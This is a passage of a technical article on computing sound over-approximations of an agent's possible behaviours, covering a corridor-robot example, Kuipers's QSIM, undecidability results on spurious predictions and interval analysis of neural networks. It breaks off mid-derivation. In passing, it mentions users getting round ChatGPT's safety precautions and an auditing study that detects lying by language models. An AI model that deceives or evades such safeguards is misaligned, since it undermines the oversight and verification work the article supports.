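# Predicting every possible behaviour of an agent from coarse qualitative models

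## What it means to predict every possible behaviour

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a thermostat, a warehouse robot, or a language model that books flights. Predicting every possible behaviour of an agent means using what we know about it, which can be quite crude, to work out a set of courses of events that is certain to include the one that happens. Engineers have computed such sets for decades, for physical systems and computer programs whose details they did not know, and have used them to prove that an accident will not occur because it lies outside the set. Whether this can work for a learned agent, whose rule for acting came from training and was not written by anyone, is a newer and less settled question.

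### A robot in a corridor

Take a cleaning robot in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The robot starts in cell 1, which has a charger, and cell 5 opens onto a staircase. At each clock tick, the robot tries to go one cell left, go one cell right, or stay. The floor is waxed, so sometimes its wheels spin and it stays where it was.

The robot is the agent, and the corridor, with its wax and stairs, is the environment. The state is what one must know about both to work out what can happen next, which here is just the number of the cell the robot is in. The robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it has seen. Suppose training gave it the policy of going right from cells 1 and 2 and left from cells 3, 4 and 5.

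A behaviour is one complete course of events, written as a sequence of states. If the wheels never spin, the robot passes through states 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 and so on for ever. If they spin on the first tick, the sequence is 1, 1, 2, 3, 2 and so on. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mathematical techniques for checking learned robot controllers, likewise defines a behaviour as a finite or endless sequence of states that begins in a permitted starting state and follows transitions the system allows.

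A specification is a precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable. For the corridor, it might be "the robot is never in cell 5", written □¬stairs ("always not stairs") in temporal logic, the usual notation for such statements. In a more complex example from Manganaris and colleagues, an office robot has to keep visiting two offices, stay out of the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. A precise specification can still be the wrong one. A cleaning robot that never leaves its charger meets the corridor specification without cleaning anything. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a report on research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes validation, which checks whether the specification meets people's needs, from verification, which checks whether the system meets the specification. Predicting a set of behaviours helps only with verification.

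Now suppose an observer does not know the policy, only that the robot moves at most one cell per tick and never goes right from cell 3. The observer cannot predict which behaviour will occur and cannot say, for example, where the robot will be at the tenth tick. But the robot starts in cell 1 and could reach cell 4 only by stepping right from cell 3, so at every tick it is in cell 1, 2 or 3, and it never reaches the stairs. This holds for every robot that fits the description.

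Let B be the set of behaviours that the system, as described, can show, and let P be the set of predicted behaviours. The prediction is sound if P contains every behaviour in B, that is, if B ⊆ P. Such a P is an over-approximation, which may also contain impossible behaviours.

Impossible behaviours usually enter the predictions through abstraction, a coarser description in which one abstract state stands for many real states. An analyst needs an abstraction when there are too many states to check one by one. Suppose "near" stands for cells 1 and 2, "middle" for cell 3 and "far" for cells 4 and 5. To keep the predictions sound, the analyst allows a step from one zone to another whenever the robot can step from some cell in the first to some cell in the second. The robot can step from cell 2 to cell 3, so "near" leads to "middle". It cannot move right from cell 3, so neither "near" nor "middle"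 leads to "far", and the proof about the stairs still holds. But the zones also allow the robot to be in the middle one tick after it starts, which is impossible because the trip from cell 1 takes two ticks. A predicted behaviour that no system fitting the model can show is called a spurious behaviour.

The predicted set also contains the sequence 1, 2, 1, which the robot with the policy above never follows because it always goes right from cell 2. This sequence is not spurious, because another robot with the same two properties could follow it and the observer cannot tell the two robots apart. Better calculation removes spurious behaviours, but ruling out a sequence like this one requires more knowledge of the agent.

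The choice of zones matters. If cells 3, 4 and 5 share a zone, the robot enters the zone that contains the staircase, and the analysis can no longer show that the robot is safe, even though it is. Cousot, in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, describes the same problem for computer programs. The erroneous states form a forbidden region, and a false alarm occurs when the over-approximation touches that region although no real execution does. Computing the exact set instead is impossible for programs in general, as Cousot explains, so any automatic method that misses nothing will raise false alarms on some programs. It may still give the right answer on the particular program that somebody cares about.

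### All and some

If every behaviour in P meets the specification, and P contains B, then every behaviour in B meets it too. The reverse inference fails because a behaviour in P that breaks the specification may be spurious, in which case it is not evidence about the system. As Kuipers (2001) states in *Qualitative Simulation*, predictions from qualitative models can therefore prove a universal statement, of the form "necessarily, such and such", but not an existential one, of the form "possibly, such and such".

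Claims that something never happens are the most important universal claims in safety work. "Every behaviour eventually reaches cell 2" is also a universal claim, but it fails in the corridor because the predicted set includes a robot whose wheels spin at every tick forever. Existential claims are more of a problem, and people want those too, such as the claim that the robot can get back to its charger in cell 1. The predicted set contains 1, 2, 1, which suggests that it can, but the actual robot never returns to cell 1 after leaving it. An over-approximation gives the same false comfort about whether an agent can finish a job, or whether an operator has some way of stopping it.

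Tests have the opposite strengths. Running the robot and watching it gives an under-approximation, a set that contains only behaviours the system can show, but perhaps not all of them. Seeing the robot in cell 3 once proves that it can get there, but a thousand runs without a fall do not prove that it cannot fall. In the terms of *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness*, a mathematical treatment of both kinds of reasoning, over-approximation may report errors that are not there but misses none, while testing reports only real errors but may miss some.

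*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) uses a circuit in a computer at Dijkstra's university to show why testing every case can be impractical. The circuit multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ multiplications was possible in principle, but at some tens of microseconds each, it would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test therefore covers a negligible fraction of the cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra concluded that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

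The "never" is a little too strong for small systems, where a tester can try everything. But placing the corridor robot in each of the five cells and noting what it does is exhaustive only if the robot's choice depends on nothing except the cell. A robot that counts its visits to cell 3 and goes right on the thousandth would pass this test. The tester therefore has to know something about the inside of the machine before a complete set of tests amounts to a proof. Dijkstra similarly argued that nobody can convincingly demonstrate that a mechanism is correct while treating it as a black box, and that the only hope is to take its structure into account.

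The two kinds of reasoning also differ in what an analyst may ignore. *Program analysis* (Bruni and Gori, 2024), a set of lecture slides, reproduces an explanation by Peter O'Hearn, the computer scientist who devised the logic they cover, which is for proving that errors exist. Someone proving a program correct may forget details along each path but has to remember all the paths, while someone proving it faulty may forget some paths but has to keep the details along the rest. The corridor zones are an example of the first kind, because they don't distinguish cell 1 from cell 2 but keep every route.

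Every bound on an agent's behaviour is relative to the model used to derive it. A single real observation outside P, the set of predicted behaviours, refutes the claim that P was sound. If somebody finds the robot on the stairs, which P excludes, then either the proof contains a mistake or the model's description was false, perhaps because fresh wax lets the robot slide two cells at once.

### Sound and useless

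A prediction can be sound without being useful. "The robot may do anything" is sound because it leaves out no behaviour, but it is a vacuous bound, one that is true but excludes nothing of interest. Meyer makes the same point in *Soundness and Completeness*, noting that an error-finding tool that rejects every program misses no error, just as a bank that refuses every card payment lets no fraud through.

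A prediction can become vacuous gradually. Suppose the observer knows that the robot moves at most one cell per tick but knows nothing about its policy. After one tick the robot is in cell 1 or 2, after two ticks in cells 1 to 3, and after three in cells 1 to 4. This proves that it will not be on the stairs before the fourth tick, which is useful if a caretaker can arrive by the third. From the fourth tick on, the observer can predict only that the robot is somewhere in the corridor. The fact about cell 3 extended the guarantee of safety from three ticks to all future ticks.

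We have to judge a bound on both soundness and tightness, where tightness means how little it includes beyond what can really happen. For error-finding tools, Meyer measures tightness by precision, the share of reported violations that are real. A tool that raises fifty alarms, two of them genuine, has a precision of 0.04, and he says programmers soon stop using such a tool. For predictions about agents, the size of the set matters less than which behaviours it includes. Whether it contains two behaviours or billions, the set is tight enough as long as none of them ends on the stairs.

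*In Defense of Soundiness* defines a sound analysis strictly, as one that models all possible executions of a program. Tool builders sometimes give up a little soundness to get a usable result. The "soundy" tools described in the article meet the strict standard except for certain language features that they cannot yet handle. A soundy result may be very useful, but it does not prove that something never happens unless the program avoids those features.

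### How much an observer knows

The usual way to look for trouble in a learned agent is red-teaming, which means trying inputs and situations on the system itself to find bad behaviour. NIST, the American standards agency, describes *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. It is a form of testing in which the tests are chosen to make the system fail. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for proofs in place of tests, noting that OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation and that users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. The paper calls for a certificate, which is a bound together with a proof or computation that others can check.

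A proof needs premises about the agent or its surroundings. Observers may know a lot or very little about a learned agent, and it is useful to distinguish five levels of knowledge.

| Grade | What the observer has | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Interface only | The means to give inputs and see outputs | Can put the robot in a cell and watch its next move |
| Logged behaviour | Records of what the agent did in use | A year of moves, from the cells it happened to visit |
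| General shape of the policy | Facts that hold for all inputs, without exact values | "It never goes right from cell 3" |
| All the weights | Every number in the trained network | Can calculate the move for any camera image, without knowing the reason for it |
| A mechanistic explanation | An account of how the network arrives at its actions | It looks for the yellow stair rail and turns back two cells away |

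"Partly known internals" covers any state of knowledge between knowing only the interface and understanding the whole mechanism. These states can't always be ranked, because someone can have the weights but no logs, or know the shape of a policy from its design without seeing the weights. Access also differs from knowledge, since a person with all the weights can compute any single response but may have no idea what the agent will do if somebody paints the stair rail grey.

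Writers on AI auditing use a shorter scale of black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they disagree about what "grey-box" means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use it for a limited view of the model's internals, such as some of its hidden activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, uses it for access to logs, prompts and records of the agent's tool calls, with no view of the internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts logs in a separate category, "outside-the-box". The difference matters greatly for proving bounds, because logs are a sample of behaviour and by themselves support only existential claims (that some behaviour occurs),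 whereas a fact about the internals may hold for every input.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether deeper access helps in practice by training small networks as auditors and varying how much of the audited model they could see, from its outputs alone to all its hidden layers. The benefit depended on the task. For estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, more queries and a larger auditor mattered more than access. For detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false response, access was decisive. For spotting lies by language models, seeing one hidden layer was crucial, and seeing more added little. However, even an auditor that is nearly always right on test cases has not proved anything about cases it has not seen, and a proof might require a layer that adds little to the auditor's accuracy.

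Three methods turn partial knowledge into a sound set of predictions, meaning one that includes every possible behaviour. Qualitative simulation, best known from the program QSIM, starts from directions and orderings, such as one quantity rising when another rises or one level lying below another, and lists every sequence of qualitative states they permit. Abstract interpretation runs a program or a neural network on whole sets of inputs at once and keeps only a coarse summary of each set, such as its smallest and largest values. Reachability analysis carries all the starting states forward in time together to find every state the system can get into, called the reachable set. Where part of the system is unknown, it replaces the missing function with a pair of upper and lower limits, called an envelope.

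## Qualitative models and the guarantee that no behaviour is missed

Qualitative simulation works from everyday knowledge that needs no numbers. For example, most people know that the deeper the water in a filling bath, the harder it presses on the drain and the faster it runs out. This is enough to rule out some possibilities. The method grew out of qualitative physics, a line of artificial intelligence research from the 1980s. Kuipers explained in 1986 that expert systems of the time often drew conclusions directly from the visible features of a case. Researchers wanted programs that could reason from the underlying mechanism, even with only rough knowledge of it.

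### Physics without numbers

Johan de Kleer and John Seely Brown described a device as a set of connected components, and each quantity in it only as positive, zero or negative. Their equations, called confluences, relate directions of change. For example, ∂X = ∂Y means that X and Y always rise, fall or stay constant together. Kenneth Forbus's qualitative process theory starts from processes, such as a flow of water between two tanks, and determines which are active. In its basic relation, one quantity rises with another provided everything else stays the same. Another influence may act in the opposite direction, so the net effect is unknown until the modeller has collected all the active processes.

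A program can use such a model to compute an envisionment, a graph of all the possible qualitative states with an arrow for each possible step between them. De Kleer and Brown's method lists the states first and then looks for the arrows, so it needs a fixed list of values from the start. Kuipers objected that a fixed list can hide distinctions that matter. A weight bobbing on a spring goes through the same cycle of signs whether its swings are growing, shrinking or staying the same, because the list has no value for how far the last swing went. An engineer who worries that the spring will snap needs that information. Kuipers's QSIM program, published in 1986, therefore adds new values as it runs.

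### A tank with a learned valve

QSIM describes a quantity by its position among its landmarks and its direction of change. Landmarks are the values that matter for that quantity, such as "empty" and "full", and the ordered list of them is the quantity space. At any moment the quantity is either at a landmark or between two neighbouring ones, and it is rising, steady or falling. For the temperature of a warming pan of water, QSIM records only "between freezing and boiling, and rising".

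A model, or qualitative differential equation, relates such quantities through constraints. Some constraints are ordinary equations, in which two quantities add up to a third or one is the rate of change of another. The most characteristic constraint, M⁺(x, y), means that x = f(y) for some function f whose slope is positive everywhere, except perhaps at the ends of its range. The modeller doesn't have to give a formula for f, so one model with this constraint stands for infinitely many exact equations.

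A later article by Kuipers works through a tank that starts empty and fills from a running tap, while water leaves through an outlet at a rate that increases with the amount in the tank. Kuipers's tank has no neural network, but suppose, as an illustration, that the outlet is a valve and a small network sets its opening based on the water level. We know only that the network opens the valve wider when the level is higher. Deeper water also presses harder on the valve, so the outflow still increases with the amount, and the constraints are the same as in Kuipers's example.

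| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| outflow = f(amount), f increasing, f(0) = 0 | More water means a faster flow out, and an empty tank lets nothing out |
| netflow + outflow = inflow | Netflow is what comes in minus what goes out |
| d(amount)/dt = netflow | The amount rises while netflow is positive |
| inflow is constant | The tap stays as it is |

At the start, the outflow is zero, so netflow equals the inflow. The amount and the outflow are rising, and netflow is falling. A moment later, the amount is between empty and full, and each is still changing in the same direction as before. QSIM treats the whole period over which this description holds as one state. It then works out every way that period can end, in five steps.

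1. For each quantity, look up all the values it could take next. A quantity that is rising between two landmarks has four options. It can reach the upper landmark and stop, reach it while still rising, stop somewhere in between (which creates a new landmark), or carry on as before while something else changes.
2. For each constraint, combine the options of the quantities it mentions, and delete the combinations that violate it.
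3. Where two constraints share a quantity, delete any combination in one that has no match in the other.
4. Assemble what is left into complete states.
5. Check each complete state, for example to see whether it repeats an earlier one.

In the tank, the inflow has one option and the other three quantities have four each, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The constraints rule out nearly all of them. In one such combination, netflow reaches zero while it is still falling, so the level peaks and then drops. This is impossible because the amount isn't changing when netflow is zero. The outflow depends only on the amount, so it isn't changing either, and since the inflow is constant, netflow can't be falling. The level therefore never overshoots its equilibrium.

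Four combinations remain. QSIM discards one because it repeats the present state. The other three are the predicted behaviours.

| Behaviour | Amount | Outflow | Netflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles below the brim | Steady at a new landmark between empty and full | Steady | Zero |
| Settles exactly at the brim | Steady at full | Steady | Zero |
| Overflows | At full and still rising | Rising | Positive and falling |

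Each of the three behaviours can occur, so none is spurious. Suppose the outflow is k times the amount in the tank, the inflow is q and the tank's capacity is F. The amount then approaches q/k, where outflow equals inflow. The level settles below the brim if k is greater than q/F, the tank overflows if k is smaller, and the level settles exactly at the brim if the two are equal. The last case requires an exact coincidence, but QSIM does not represent probabilities, so it lists this case with the others.

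The prediction guarantees that the level never falls and never swings up and down, whatever the network's weights are. It does not exclude a flood, because the network may open the valve too little. But if the outflow from a full tank exceeds the inflow, then netflow is negative at the brim and the amount can neither stand still nor rise there, which leaves only the first behaviour. An engineer could establish this fact with a single measurement on a full tank, and together with the model it guarantees the first behaviour in every run. Kuipers removes the same two behaviours with numerical limits on the tank's size, the inflow and the outflow function.

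### Why the list is complete

The Guaranteed Coverage Theorem states that QSIM's graph describes every solution of every exact equation that fits the model and the initial state. In set notation, this is B ⊆ P.

Kuipers's 1986 proof follows one true solution through the algorithm. At the start, the solution matches the initial description. Suppose the graph includes the solution's states so far. The algorithm's first step must then include the solution's next values among the options, because the table of options is exhaustive. This follows from elementary calculus, since a continuous quantity can't get past a landmark without passing through it, and a continuous rate of change can't go from positive to negative without being zero on the way. The solution's next state also satisfies every constraint, because the solution satisfies the equations behind them. QSIM deletes only what contradicts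 a constraint or a proved fact about such equations, so it keeps this state. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

The filters are designed to keep a state when in doubt, because deleting even one real state destroys the guarantee, while a filter that is too weak only leaves spurious behaviours in the graph. Earlier simulators used collections of special rules about which quantity must reach its limit first. Kuipers found it hard to be sure that such a collection was complete and that programmers had written every rule correctly, so he replaced the rules with one simple test that covers all the cases and is easy to prove right. Anyone who relies on a computed bound also benefits from a small set of deletions that can be checked.

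The theorem holds only if every quantity changes smoothly and changes direction only finitely many times in any finite period. This excludes functions such as t² sin(1/t), which changes direction infinitely many times near zero. The model must also include everything that affects the tank, such as a second tap.

Shults and Kuipers (1997), in *Proving properties of continuous systems*, add that the simulation has to finish. They call a graph closed when every branch ends in a state of rest, in a repeating cycle, or at the edge of the model's range, as when the tank overflows. If the graph is still open, a real behaviour may be missing because the program has not reached it yet. Some graphs never close in QSIM's normal mode. A spring with friction, for instance, swings a little less far each time, and every swing can produce a new landmark. If the modeller forbids new landmarks and accepts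 looser matches between states, every qualitative model has a finite closed graph. However, the graph then no longer distinguishes growing swings from shrinking ones, which is the distinction new landmarks were meant to capture.

### Asking questions of the graph

A person can check three behaviours by reading them, but for larger graphs Shults and Kuipers wrote a program called TL, which checks statements in temporal logic. These statements combine words about time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until", with "necessarily", which means on every branch that starts at the current state, and "possibly", which means on at least one of those branches.

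By the main theorem, any universal statement that holds in a closed graph also holds for every solution of every equation that fits the model. A statement is universal if it contains no "possibly" once each "not" has been moved inwards until it applies only to simple facts. "It is not possible that the tank overflows" is universal because it becomes "necessarily, the tank never overflows". "The tank can settle below the brim" is not universal, because "can" means "possibly", so the graph alone can't prove it.

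"Possibly" statements also carry over if someone confirms that every branch of the graph matches a real solution. The three cases for k confirm this for the tank, so a valve of this kind can cause a flood, though any particular valve may still be safe.

A proof that the level "eventually" settles does not show that it settles in finite time. Many systems approach their resting state for ever without reaching it, and QSIM counts this as arrival at time infinity. Shults and Kuipers provide a separate term for events that happen in finite time.

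TL's method has proved useful facts about controllers that the modeller knew only in outline. The slides *Scaling Up in Size and Knowledge* describe a water tank whose controller blends three rules. It shuts the outlet when the level is low, opens it fully when the level is high, and otherwise adjusts the opening in proportion to the level. Simulating the rules separately produced 3, 21 and 34 behaviours respectively. The checker proved that the first rule always brings the level up into the target band and that the second always pushes a high level down. Under the third rule, the level eventually settles at a stable point inside the band from each of 16 initial states. These results assume limits on the inflow, including that a fully open outlet can drain the water faster than it arrives.

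The same slides contain a more mixed result, for a controller that reacts to both the present error and the accumulated error. QSIM predicted 17 behaviours, and the system came to rest in only 12 of them, so the checker could not prove that it always comes to rest. It did prove that wherever the system comes to rest, the error is zero and the resting point is stable. The graph alone is not enough to determine whether the other five behaviours are real or spurious.

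### Spurious behaviours that no program can remove

QSIM predicted only real behaviours for the tank, but it also predicts spurious ones for a spring. A weight on a frictionless spring obeys d²x/dt² = −f(x), where f is some increasing function that is zero at the centre. QSIM follows the weight through one full swing back to the centre. It can't determine whether the weight is then moving as fast as it did at the start, more slowly or faster, so it predicts all three. Similar ambiguities arise later in the run, and the graph fills up with behaviours in which the weight gains speed over one swing and loses it over another.

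Only the steady swing is possible. The equation keeps the weight's total energy, ½v² + ∫₀ˣ f(y) dy, constant, where v is the speed. The integral is zero at the centre, so the weight passes the centre at the same speed every time, whatever f is. QSIM fails to rule out other behaviours because it works out each state from the one before, and a qualitative state is too coarse to record the energy's value.

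Users can filter out the spurious behaviours predicted for springs. Yılmaz and Say (2011), in *Causes of Ineradicable Spurious Predictions in Qualitative Simulation*, point out that a proof that a behaviour is spurious also shows how to build a filter that deletes it. Fouché and Kuipers turned the energy argument into such a filter in 1992, and other researchers found and eliminated several more kinds of spurious behaviour. In 2001 Kuipers suspected that adding filters would never remove them all, and in 2003 Cem Say and Levent Akın proved that no program using QSIM's vocabulary can be both sound and free of spurious behaviours.

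Say and Akın's proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that there is no such method. They showed that a perfect simulator would provide one.

Yılmaz and Say later built a version from very few ingredients. For an equation such as x² − 2y² − 1 = 0, the model has a constant quantity for each unknown, and constraints for addition and multiplication force the left-hand side to be zero. These constraints allow the unknowns to be any real numbers that satisfy the equation. To restrict them to whole numbers, the model adds a clock, sin t, and a wave, sin(Xt), for each unknown X, all of which QSIM can express through rates of change and products. The clock first returns to zero at t = π, and at that moment sin(Xt) is zero exactly when X is a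 whole number.

The last quantity, F, links the waves to the clock. F × sin t must equal the sum of the squares of the waves, and F must stay finite. If any unknown is not a whole number, then at t = π the sum is positive while sin t is zero, so no finite F can satisfy the condition. The model therefore has a behaviour only if the equation has a whole-number solution. Running the simulator once for each combination of positive and negative unknowns covers the solutions without zeros, and substituting zeros beforehand covers the rest. A simulator that never produced spurious behaviours would output no behaviours when there is no solution, which would solve Hilbert's problem. No algorithm can solve that problem in general, so some models must produce behaviours that the simulator can't classify as real or spurious, and a sound simulator has to keep them.

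A smaller vocabulary does not help much. Yılmaz and Say proved that the difficulty remains with only addition and constancy, as long as a model can switch from one set of constraints to another while it runs. If the model can also use multiplication and rates of change, the difficulty remains even without switching. These proofs do not use the "increasing function" constraint, the most qualitative part of QSIM. Yılmaz and Say remark that removing the distinction between negative and other numbers might produce a perfect simulator, but its only output would be the vacuous bound that everything is possible.

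In *Provably Spurious Qualitative Simulation Predictions That Just Won't Go Away*, Taşdemir and Say asked whether a single simulator could at least remove every behaviour that can be proved spurious. This is also impossible for a sound simulator that answers in finite time and never takes back what it has printed. QSIM's vocabulary can describe a computer running any program, so for any such simulator Q, they construct a model whose program runs Q on that same model and waits for the answer.

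If Q rejects the model as contradictory, the program ends normally, so the model has a real behaviour that Q has missed. A sound simulator never misses a real behaviour, so Q must accept the model. But then the program switches to constraints under which a positive constant equals zero, so the model has no behaviours and Q's prediction is spurious. Almost any other sufficiently powerful simulator could detect this contradiction, but it would fail to detect a different one. Taşdemir and Say also show that some contradictions take exponential time to find, so a simulator with a practical time limit will output further spurious behaviours.

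These theorems are less alarming than they sound for someone who wants to prove that an accident can't happen, because they don't affect soundness. They mean that better calculation may sometimes be unable to settle whether a predicted accident could really happen, and both pairs of authors concede that sensible users would not submit models like the ones in the proofs. According to Yılmaz and Say, the spurious behaviours that really annoy users are those that a filter could remove.

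### When there are too many real behaviours

The large number of behaviours has been a more practical obstacle. Clancy (1997) reports in *Solving Complexity and Ambiguity Problems within Qualitative Simulation* that simulations of complex systems often became intractable or gave an ambiguous description, which raised doubts about using the method on real-world problems. According to the slides on QSIM, real behaviours cause more of the trouble than spurious ones. Fouche (1991) studied many envisionment graphs and traced most of the growth in the number of behaviours to two causes.

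QSIM branches on the order of unrelated events, even though that order usually doesn't matter. If two tanks in different buildings are filling up, QSIM creates a branch for each tank filling first and another for both filling at the same time. Ten unrelated events can happen in 3,628,800 different orders, even without ties.

Chatter happens when nothing in the model fixes a quantity's direction of change. Clancy and Kuipers (1997), in *Static and dynamic abstraction solves the problem of chatter in qualitative simulation*, give the example of three tanks in a row, joined by tubes. The net flow into the middle tank is the flow from the first tank minus the flow to the third. Both flows are rising at first, and the model does not determine which rises faster. The net flow can therefore rise, level off, fall, level off and rise again, any number of times. QSIM lists each pattern as a separate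 behaviour and never finishes, although every other quantity in the system moves steadily in one direction. Chatter can also spread to quantities that depend on the chattering one.

Researchers first tried to determine the missing direction from second and third derivatives, which works for some models. They also tried ignoring the direction of chosen quantities throughout the run, but that discards information that is useful elsewhere and can allow spurious behaviours. Clancy and Kuipers instead replace the whole chattering region with one abstract state, in which the quantity is "rising, steady or falling". Their first algorithm finds the region by exploring it, which takes a lot of computation when many quantities chatter. Their second derives the region from the constraints. For the first algorithm, they prove that the shortened graph describes the same real courses of events as the original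 for quantities that don't chatter, and at least as many for those that do, so the prediction stays sound.

A program called DecSIM addresses the ordering problem by splitting the model into loosely connected parts and simulating them separately, comparing the timing of events only where one part affects another. The extra bookkeeping makes it slower on small systems. For two tanks, one draining into the other, DecSIM took 0.8 seconds and QSIM 0.2, according to the slides. For nine tanks in a chain, DecSIM took 12 seconds and QSIM 806, and for seven tanks in a loop, the times were 116 and 14,474 seconds. By 2001 Kuipers judged that the two remedies had, in principle, eliminated intractable branching. That holds for branches that make no difference to the modeller, but a large system whose parts affect one another strongly may still have a great many behaviours that matter to the modeller.

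### What a learned agent offers such a model

The bound on the tank needed one fact about the network, that the outflow increases with the level. This can't be established from logs, but it can be guaranteed by the network's design. If every weight is positive and every unit applies a smooth, increasing function, raising the input raises every unit in the first layer, which raises every unit in the second, and so on to the output. By the chain rule, the slope of the output is a sum of products of positive numbers, so it is positive whatever the sizes of the weights.

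The ReLU, a popular kind of unit, is flat for negative inputs and has a corner at zero, so a network of ReLUs does not strictly satisfy M⁺. In 1986 Kuipers also sketched a constraint that fits ReLUs better, for functions that rise between two points and are flat outside them. The difference is harmless in the tank example, because if the valve stays shut until the water reaches a certain depth, the level rises faster until then but the same three outcomes remain possible.

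A second input causes a more serious problem. Suppose the network also reads the water temperature. Positive weights still guarantee that it opens the valve wider for a higher level, but only if the temperature stays the same. The relation between level and valve opening is now Forbus's rather than Kuipers's. If the water cools while the level is rising, the network may close the valve, and the proof that the level never falls no longer holds. The modeller has to add the temperature, and whatever is known about how it changes, to the model.

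Memory causes a similar problem. A network that responds to the last ten minutes of readings can open the valve by different amounts at the same level, so the outflow is not a function of the level. The level may then overshoot and swing. If the memory is one simple quantity, such as the accumulated error in the controller with 17 predicted behaviours, it can go into the model as a variable, but a recurrent network may have thousands of internal quantities whose meaning nobody knows.

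Modelling every unit in an ordinary network as a QSIM variable would achieve little, even with all the weights available. Training usually produces both positive and negative weights, so some inputs push a typical unit up while others push it down, and the signs alone do not determine the net effect. The unit chatters, as do the units that depend on it, and the model predicts only that the output will be "rising, steady or falling". The magnitudes of the weights would resolve the ambiguity, but a purely qualitative description discards them.

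A language model that books flights is harder still to describe in these terms, because its input is text, and texts have no order from less to more. Its surroundings do contain suitable quantities, such as the balance of a travel account. Suppose the agent can pay only from this account, can't top it up, and can't overdraw it. The balance then never rises, and total spending never exceeds the opening balance. This holds for every possible behaviour and assumes nothing about the agent's policy, much like the proof that the corridor robot can't reach the stairs before the fourth tick. The model represents the agent's decisions as a quantity that may change in any direction the account allows, so the bound comes entirely from the account. Such a model can limit how much the agent spends, but it can't show that the agent will book the right flight.

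## Abstract interpretation of neural networks

Qualitative simulation discards the sizes of a trained network's weights, even though anyone who has the network can read them. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s to analyse computer programs, uses these numbers without requiring anyone to understand what they are for. It starts with a coarse summary of all the permitted inputs and applies the network's calculations to it. If the resulting summary of the outputs contains nothing forbidden, the specification holds.

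### Calculating with summaries

The concrete domain consists of sets of actual states, such as the set {1, 2, 5} of cells where a robot in a corridor might be. The abstract domain consists of summaries of these sets, which in the simplest case are intervals. An abstraction map α turns a set into its tightest summary, so α({1, 2, 5}) = [1, 5]. A concretisation map γ turns a summary back into the set of all states it allows, so γ([1, 5]) = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. Applying α and then γ never loses a state, but it may add some, here cells 3 and 4. For every set S and summary a, S ⊆ γ(a) must hold exactly when α(S) lies within a.

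Each operation f in the program also needs an abstract counterpart f♯ that works on summaries. The counterpart is sound if

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)) for every summary a.

An operation on summaries is sound if, for every state the old summary allows, the new summary allows the result of applying the real operation to that state. For example, adding 1 to [1, 5] gives [2, 6]. Sound operations stay sound when we chain them, so checking a short list of operations once is enough to prove soundness for a program of any length. In some useful domains, some sets have no tightest summary, so tools that use these domains do without α and rely on the soundness condition alone.

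Abstract interpretation loses precision more easily than soundness. For example, if x lies in [1, 5], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−4, 4], although the answer is always 0, because it treats the two occurrences of x as independent.

### Loops

A program with a loop may run for any number of steps, so an analyst can't simply follow it to the end. Consider the corridor robot that counts its visits to cell 3 and goes right on the thousandth. Its counter n starts at 0, and the loop adds 1 per visit as long as n < 1000. The set S of values that n can have at the top of the loop satisfies

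S = {0} ∪ {n + 1 : n ∈ S and n < 1000}.

A solution S of such an equation is called a fixpoint, because putting S into the right-hand side gives S back. The smallest fixpoint contains exactly the values that n takes. An interval analysis approaches it from below, computing [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on. This takes a thousand rounds here and would never finish if the loop had no limit.

The Cousots' remedy is widening, which compares successive summaries and moves any limit that is still changing to a safe distance, often to infinity. After [0, 0] and [0, 1], it gives [0, ∞). Another round of the loop produces nothing outside this interval, so the analysis can stop. Any summary that contains the starting value and that the loop can't leave contains every value n will ever have. One more round without widening then recovers some precision. The loop adds 1 only to numbers below 1000, so n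 lies in [0, 1000], and when the loop ends n must be exactly 1000. The analysis therefore keeps the fatal step to the right.

### Four ways to bound the same network

An ordinary feedforward network is a program without loops, so analysing it requires no widening. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple function, usually the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Interval analysis calculates the upper limit of a weighted sum by using the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight.

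A network with two units is enough to show what goes wrong and how to repair it. Let x lie in [−1, 1], and let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, so y lies in [0, 1] when x lies in [−1, 1]. Interval analysis bounds each ReLU's output by [0, 1] and therefore their sum by [0, 2]. If the specification requires y ≤ 1.5, the analysis reports a possible violation that cannot occur. The sum could reach 2 only if both units output 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

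One fix is to split the input range at x = 0. On the left half, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1]. On the right half, ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and ReLU(−x) is 0. Each half gives y in [0, 1], so their union does too.

Linear relaxation gets the same answer without splitting. It bounds each unit by straight lines in x instead of by fixed numbers. If the input z of a ReLU ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the graph of the ReLU lies below the line that joins its endpoints:

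ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

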